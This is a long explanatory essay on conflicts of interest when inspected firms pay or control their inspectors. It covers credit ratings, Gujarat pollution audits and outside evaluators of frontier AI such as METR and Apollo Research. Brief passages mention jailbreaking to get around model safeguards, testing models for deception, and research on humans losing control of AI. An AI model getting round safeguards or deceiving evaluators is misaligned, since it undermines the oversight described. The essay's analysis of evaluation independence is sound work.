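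By these figures, Epoch depends much more on one philanthropic foundation than on OpenAI. That makes it easier for Epoch to publish a disappointing score for o3, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The foundation's co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic, whose models Epoch ranks against those of other developers. Epoch also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains if the industry does well. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Readers can at least use the list to judge the risk, which the mathematicians who wrote the original problems could not do.

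### Researchers who take no money

A professor with a public grant and no links to industry still needs an account with the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that the terms of service of seven leading developers commonly forbid methods that safety research requires, such as jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could help an enemy attack the United States has to try to make it do so. The developer can then suspend the account or threaten to sue.

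Research on AI depends on the developers more than research on social media did on the platforms. Anyone can read a public post on X, but a chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked for them, so a developer can stop a researcher's work by closing their account.

In July 2023 several developers promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. By early 2025 some were paying researchers who found security holes, but none of the seven offered full protection for broader safety research. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have more protection, because many companies promise not to take legal action against them and the US Justice Department has its own safeguards for good-faith work. Stanford HAI proposes a similar safe harbour for AI, an idea that more than 350 researchers and advocates supported in an open letter in March 2024.

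Deciding who is acting in good faith is difficult. A scientist trying to extract instructions for a weapon triggers a developer's filters much as a criminal would. If the developer decides, it could protect friendly researchers and suspend awkward ones without breaking its promise. A university or a public body could approve researchers instead, but developers would have to accept its decisions even when they disliked the researchers' findings.

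A safe harbour would also protect only what researchers can learn by questioning a model, which doesn't include how millions of other people use it. Strauss and colleagues propose a system of graded access to developers' records, with personal details protected. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. With these records, a researcher could check whether a developer had changed its model during an experiment, which the academics who worked with Meta had no way to do. Companies would probably resist, since the same records could help people sue them.

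## What happens when the inspected firm pays the inspector?

Companies usually choose and pay the people who inspect them. Under this client-pays model, a company hires the accountants who check its books, a manufacturer hires the laboratory that tests its products, and a borrower pays the agency that rates its debt. These inspectors sometimes tell clients what they want to hear, and much more so when nobody checks their work.

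The model survives partly because it is hard to get anyone else to pay. Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, then began charging borrowers in the early 1970s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats an observation that the change coincided with the arrival of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) suggests that the model has economic benefits, since it has persisted despite its known drawbacks.

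### When reputation is enough

Defenders of the client-pays model usually argue that inspectors need a good reputation, because clients have no reason to buy reports that people don't believe. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) told an analyst in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", shortly before the collapse of many mortgage investments to which it had given top ratings.

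Reputation works only under certain conditions. Suppose an inspector cares about nothing but money and is deciding whether to shade a report, that is, to make it kinder than the evidence justifies. Shading pays if:

profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose keeping a client is worth $1 million to an inspector, and getting caught shading a report in the client's favor would cost the inspector $10 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $500,000, so the inspector comes out ahead by shading the report. The expected loss equals the client's value at a 10% chance, so reputation protects the public only if the chance of exposure is higher than that.

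Shading is more attractive when exposure is delayed. If exposure comes ten years later and the inspector discounts future money at 7% a year, the $10 million loss is worth about $5.1 million today. The chance of exposure would then have to be above about 20% to make shading unprofitable.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, build a similar condition into a model of credit ratings. An agency sets its fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating to the issuer, the company that is selling the investment. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, so the agency earns nothing from a bad one. If the agency knowingly gives a bad investment a good rating and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating if:

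*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*

Here *f* is the fee, *e* is the chance that the agency's private assessment is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the value of the agency's future business. With a fee of $1 million, future business worth $10 million and an assessment that is right 80% of the time, the agency has a 20% chance of exposure if 25% of bad investments default. Its expected loss from inflating a rating is then $2 million, which is more than the fee, so it is honest. In a boom, when perhaps only 10% of bad investments default, the chance of exposure falls to 8% and the expected loss to $800,000, so the agency inflates the rating. Bolton and colleagues also expect inflation to be worse in booms because more investors then take ratings at face value.

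The model makes reputation a stronger deterrent by assuming that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default. If they recognised only half the lies, the 20% chance of exposure in the example would fall to 10%, and the agency would no longer lose by inflating its ratings.

Even honest agencies can produce inflated ratings if issuers shop around. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a weak investment a good rating 20% of the time, and the agencies' mistakes are unrelated. An issuer that approaches two agencies with a weak investment has a 36% chance of getting at least one good rating, and can publish that one alone. This is one reason investors in the model can be better off with one agency than with two.

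In 2008 the main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge issuers in advance. Bolton and colleagues calculate that this would remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still hide bad ratings unless agencies had to publish all of them. An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into getting the rating right.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

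The best evidence on the client-pays model comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

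In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for four changes, which ran through 2009 and 2010.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
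- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings (back-checks), usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

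The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

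The table gives approximate results for all the pollutants together, based on the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they had been assigned to a plant than when the plant had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks auditors can't be objective, although inventing a measurement is a different problem from the unconscious bias found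 in laboratory experiments.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Most of the improvement was in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants made the difference larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

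The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and they were also the most likely to be penalized if a report was honest. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

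### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution even in the first year, before the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus helped too, unless something else changed at the same time.

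The evidence that the repeat visits helped is weaker. Late in the experiment, auditors became more accurate at plants that had hired them if engineers had recently checked one of their clients. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, since an auditor whom nobody checked could have taken the extra money and kept inventing figures.

No result isolates the effect of paying auditors from a central fund. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes supported each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. Without the repeat visits, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but not evidence that changing who pays the auditor would be enough on its own.

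The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors. Pollution is also easier to check than most things inspectors judge, because a second person can measure it again.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies provide a longer record, including a change in who paid. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared.

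S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a higher rating, as one would expect if payment caused the increase. But Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, measured how much a downgrade would hurt a client by studying loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney, for example, took out a $2.25 billion loan in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further step to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year, a difference that an impartial agency would ignore.

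When a downgrade would have cost a company one standard deviation more, the agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade it in any quarter, a reduction of 26% from the average. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable to the agency. Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loans over time, so the result does not depend on which companies chose such loans or which agency they chose. It also held when commodity prices crashed and the affected companies' troubles were hard to hide.

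The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the problem. They charged more interest when a downgrade would be costly, then sold those loans sooner. The funds and other investors who bought them demanded less compensation for the risk, so the least informed investors probably lost the most. Moody's and S&P later reached large settlements with the US government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their commitment to impartiality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that this changed how the agencies rated these loans.

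Becker and Milbourn found that more competition among rating agencies went with worse ratings, the opposite of what policymakers have often hoped. They studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In industries where Fitch grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and S&P's became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one analysis, when Fitch had a small share of the market, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch had a large share.

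Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduces an agency's future profits, and with them the value of its reputation. In the earlier example, if competition halved the loss from exposure to $5 million, the chance of exposure needed to keep the inspector honest would double to 20%. Fitch doesn't seem to have grown mainly in industries where defaults were hard to predict, because companies' accounts predicted defaults as well in the industries where it grew as elsewhere. In another study that Becker and Milbourn cite, however, ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered a market that had only one agency.

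### Ratings that investors pay for

If issuer payment were the only problem with credit ratings, agencies paid by investors should produce better ones. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which is paid by issuers, was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which is paid by its subscribers. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies' risks more accurately.

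*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors paid, and found a more mixed result. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. Agencies also differ in skill and methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of payment.

Investors have their own interests in a bond's rating, because a downgrade that lowers the bond's price loses money for its owners and makes money for those who have bet against it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a poor rating.

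Secrecy may matter as much as who pays. Life insurers increasingly hold debt with private ratings, which agencies do not publish. Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that a Columbia Business School study found these ratings systematically understate risk. Private ratings were typically two or three notches higher than public ratings for debt with the same risk of loss, according to The Royal Gazette. The rating agency KBRA objected that the study relied on accounting measures of losses and did not support such broad conclusions. If the study is right, inflated ratings may be less likely to be caught when fewer people see them.

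Egan-Jones is now one of the main suppliers of private ratings, and in late 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating it, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025). The Columbia researchers' data did not identify which agency issued each rating.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Vale had hired the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which had certified the dam as stable in 2018.

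The dam's failure made this mistake impossible to overlook, but an inspector deciding whether to sign has to consider how likely a dam is to fail. Suppose an inspector would lose a client worth $1 million by refusing to sign, and thinks the dam has a 2% chance of collapsing. On financial grounds alone, refusing is worthwhile only if exposure would cost the inspector more than $50 million. There is a 98% chance that the dam stands and the certificate looks correct. One disaster cannot show that payment caused a bad certificate, or how often paid inspectors are wrong, but it does show how much harm can occur before anyone discovers a mistake.

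### Where client-paid inspection works

Inspectors often do their job even when the firm they inspect pays them. Manufacturers pay laboratories such as UL, an American testing company, to check that electrical goods are safe, and shops and insurers routinely rely on the results. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, auditors who imagined working for the company still usually refused to approve its accounting. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of the rating agencies Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Even in the industries where Fitch, a rival agency, was strongest, companies with risky ratings defaulted more than twice as often as those with safe ones.

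It is hard to say how much better these inspectors would be if someone else paid them, because researchers have little to compare them with. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. But circumstances can give an inspector reason to be honest, either by making dishonesty more likely to be exposed or by making exposure more damaging.

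Inspectors who give a false result are more likely to be caught when the standard is clear. If a rule states how hot a plug may get, a second laboratory can repeat the test and show that the first was wrong. A credit rating is harder to check because it is a forecast, and an honest forecast that turns out wrong can look much like a dishonest one.

Inspecting the inspectors has the same effect. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit oversight board. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. If such a body re-examined 20% of audits and caught three-quarters of the shaded reports among them, a shaded report would have a 15% chance of being exposed. That would be enough to keep the inspector in the original example honest.

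Investors who lose money because an auditor missed a fraud can sue, which makes exposure more expensive for the auditor. If damages raised the auditor's total loss from $10 million to $40 million, a 2.5% chance of exposure would be enough to deter the auditor from overlooking a fraud.

An inspector with many clients also has more to lose. If each client is worth $1 million, and an inspector caught slanting one client's report would lose all the others, each additional client adds $1 million to the possible loss.

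| Number of clients | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 million | 100% |
| 6 | $5 million | 20% |
| 11 | $10 million | 10% |
| 101 | $100 million | 1% |

This works only if the other clients want a strict inspector. A company that needs investors to trust its accounts has a reason to avoid a discredited auditor. Many of Gujarat's factories wanted only a report that satisfied the regulator, so an auditor known to be lenient suited them. In a separate study, Duflo and colleagues still found some evidence that auditors there with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

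The people who sign a report may also have much less to lose from a damaged reputation than their firm does. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients, which should have given the firm a strong reason to be strict with each one. But Enron was one of its largest clients, and for the partners who handled the account, losing it may have been a bigger and more immediate threat than damage to the firm's name.

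## How independent are the outside assessors of frontier AI models?

The best-known assessors of frontier models depend more on developers' permission than on their money. METR refuses payment from AI companies, while Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges them. Neither can examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

These groups attracted little attention until September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers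 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who should pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

### Donations and free models

METR receives donations and has a small contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

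METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. Under that rule, people with salaries and shares at the companies METR scrutinises could have paid for nearly half its work. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs.

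METR still accepts free use of developers' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This counts as commercial funding, although METR says it takes no funding from AI companies. METR raised $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay to use released models if a developer withdrew free access, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

METR also needs staff who understand how developers build and test their models, and competes with the developers for them. Its employees include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' employees.

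Gyges (2026) quotes that disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the question with an unqualified no. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The negotiation experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman offer little reassurance about such ties, because they tested only a short chat with a client, which is very different from years of friendship. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

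### Fees and investors

Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended the grant to the Tarbell Center, runs Apollo Research. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries. Apollo generally charges developers the market price for its work. It refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

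Fees can be steadier than donations. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its savings. An assessor in that position might be more anxious to please its next donor than a well-paid contractor is to please any one client.

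Apollo's finances became more complicated in January 2026, when it changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public mission as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. It raised money from a group of investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate team to sell software that monitors AI agents. It wants to sell first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents.

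A developer could therefore buy both an evaluation and a monitoring product from Apollo. Suppose it pays a flat $200,000 for the evaluation and $2 million a year for the software. Apollo would gain nothing directly from a favourable evaluation, but a harsh one could put the larger contract at risk. Apollo's published norms cover grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, but do not mention sales of other products. American regulators had the same concern in 2000 about accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited.

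Apollo has reserved one of the three seats on its board for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, and who is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first person to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticised that company. One director out of three can object to a decision but can't block it alone, unless the company's rules give that director a special vote.

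### Donors with shares in Anthropic

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that money from Anthropic shares was paying for METR, Anthropic's own safety evaluator. He said that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund Coefficient Giving, which funds METR. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check the allegation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, also criticised METR's links to Anthropic's investors.

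Moskovitz holds a stake in Anthropic, but he said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. However, its main funder is Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation.

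The evidence that this money reaches METR is much weaker. METR's list of donors doesn't include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds with unnamed contributors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving, then under its old name, gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, and that METR has since deliberately sought other donors. None of this supports Bass's claim that METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz.

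METR has a better-documented link to another investor in Anthropic. It acknowledges donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic's announcement at the time also named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an investor. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy he founded with his wife. METR does not publish the size of each donation, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on either man.

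Other organisations that assess developers rely more heavily on donors with Anthropic shares. Epoch AI receives nearly all its disclosed donations from Coefficient Giving. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which grades developers' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method, and Anthropic consistently ranks first. But SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is a critic's account and contains some careless figures. For example, it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

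The personal connections are closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced the foundation's grants.

Moskovitz's reply rules out personal enrichment but not an institutional conflict of interest, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away if their price rises. If the holding is worth $7.7 billion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation $77 million, slightly more than METR raised in six months. Only an unusually damaging assessment would cause such a fall, and the prospect would sway only a donor who cared more about the loss than about an honest answer. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both given heavily to reduce risks from AI, so they may welcome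 alarming findings about AI in general, even though mild findings about Anthropic may be better for their investments.

Bias of that kind should show up as gentler treatment of Anthropic than of OpenAI or Google for the same fault. Readers of METR's work would find this hard to check, because METR tried to avoid inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies in its 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

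### Governments and leaderboards

Publicly funded assessors do not depend on clients or donors for money. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both part of government, have tested models before release. They have mostly done so under voluntary agreements, so, like METR, they rely on developers to grant them access. Their governments may also want things from developers, such as new data centres, which would give officials a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. Britain has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, and CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing".

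Government and private assessors also overlap. The AI Security Institute is both a donor to METR and a partner, so if both judged a model safe, their verdicts would not be completely independent.

Commercial leaderboards rank models and may sell services to the companies that make them. The best known is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a university project and became a company in 2025. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns millions of these votes into a ranking, which developers quote when they launch a model. It also sells evaluations to developers.

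*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies, which could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one that did best. Singh and colleagues identified 27 versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best version gives a developer the same advantage as choosing the luckiest of several versions on FrontierMath. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. A developer with more data can learn what voters like and train its next model to provide it.

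LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that private testing helps developers learn which version people prefer, and that a company that submits fewer versions has not been treated unfairly. That defence works if every developer knew about the option and had the resources to use it. It doesn't address the statistical problem that a score chosen from 27 is less informative than a score from one attempt. Several of the critics also had a conflict of interest, because they worked for Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard.

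Firms that sell training data have another kind of conflict of interest when they rank models. Scale AI hires experts to write example answers for developers, and it also publishes rankings based on private tests. If the same experts write the training answers and grade the tests, a client's model may do well because it has learned their tastes, even if nobody cheats. In 2025 Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale AI, which ranks Meta's competitors.

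### Who decides what an assessor sees

A developer usually chooses who assesses its model, when, and with what information. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that when developers gave outsiders deeper access than ordinary customers get, they did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. The developers could also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

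Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. An auditor at the second level sees more private information and examines risks across the company. An auditor at the highest level could rule out any serious deception by the company. The best assessments at the time reached only the first level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the top two.

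Even with better access, assessors would still have to rely on unreliable tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results apply to a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An assessor who plays down an ambiguous test result is therefore much harder to catch than a pollution auditor who invents a reading.

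The Frontier Model Forum, which gives the developers' view, says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it, because the company's staff know their systems best. It says developers decide when to bring in assessors, and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be most informative, and should provide only the minimum information necessary. It also says that there are no agreed technical standards and that assessors need a sustainable source of income.

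The Forum represents companies that would prefer to reveal less, but the security risk is genuine. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and later systematically probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Someone who stole an assessor's files on an unreleased model's weaknesses could do real harm. Even so, what counts as "minimum necessary" depends on who decides, and the Forum leaves most of that judgement to the company being assessed.

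### A veto, a quiet exit and a desk in the office

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with developers as informal, with no guaranteed access. Its later agreements have been more formal, and during 2026 they gave it more freedom to publish.

| METR's work in 2026 | Could a developer stop publication? | What could a developer remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Yes | Sensitive information |
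| Exercise with four developers | No, but it could withdraw without explanation | Any private information about itself |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | No | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |

In the exercise with four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company before the company decided what METR could disclose. Until then, any company could leave without the public being told why, or even that it had taken part. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave after reading their private reports, the public report will cover four companies, only one of which has a serious problem. Even if every finding were correct, readers would underestimate how common serious problems are in the industry.

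METR said it noted redactions in the public report only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that it challenged relatively few of them. It also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. Careful editors drop weak claims too, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but had no right to approve it.

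Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is excessive, without revealing the redacted text.

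Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR evaluators at Anthropic are bound by confidentiality agreements and cannot share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can check the team's conclusions. The following month, Anthropic still redacted important passages of METR's report on the company's research pace, which shows that a developer can keep important evidence from readers even after giving up its veto.

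Anthropic compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The first objection is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. But removing METR would now be public, which makes it harder than quietly declining to renew an unannounced contract.

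Anthropic has created three levels of access for outside assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is so far the only assessor at the highest level. Assessors at the middle level receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic decides who belongs at each level, so it could promote an assessor it likes or demote one it doesn't without breaking any promise.

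Access also depends on whether a company's employees feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared. But even an evaluator with full access to OpenAI's files would learn less if the staff were too frightened to explain them.

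### When METR criticised Anthropic

METR's adverse finding of May 2026 shows how much criticism one of these arrangements allowed. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence.

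The lowest answer employees could give was that this was unlikely within three months, meaning a chance below 50%, so estimates of 2% and 45% would have counted as the same answer. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, but not the employees who had given the lowest answer. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, however, and METR called Anthropic's summary inaccurate.

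METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of the review on 27 April. The original assessed the report as it stood. The other left out METR's criticism of the inaccurate summary and a smaller complaint, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both problems. METR published the two versions together on 8 May and recommended the original to readers. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed publication without removing anything.

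The criticism was specific and embarrassing, but it had few consequences for Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Opus 4.6 had also been on sale for months, so the review could not delay its launch. A harder test of independence would come if an assessor found, in the week before a planned release, that the model was too dangerous to release.

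Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and moved its team into Anthropic's offices in October. In October and November, it published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could request an outside review of that report but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discussed it.

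Anthropic may value criticism, or it may prefer an assessor whose criticisms it can tolerate, much as the drug companies preferred cardiologists whose methods suited them. Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations only if METR rejected one of Anthropic's main conclusions and the company had to decide whether to invite it back.

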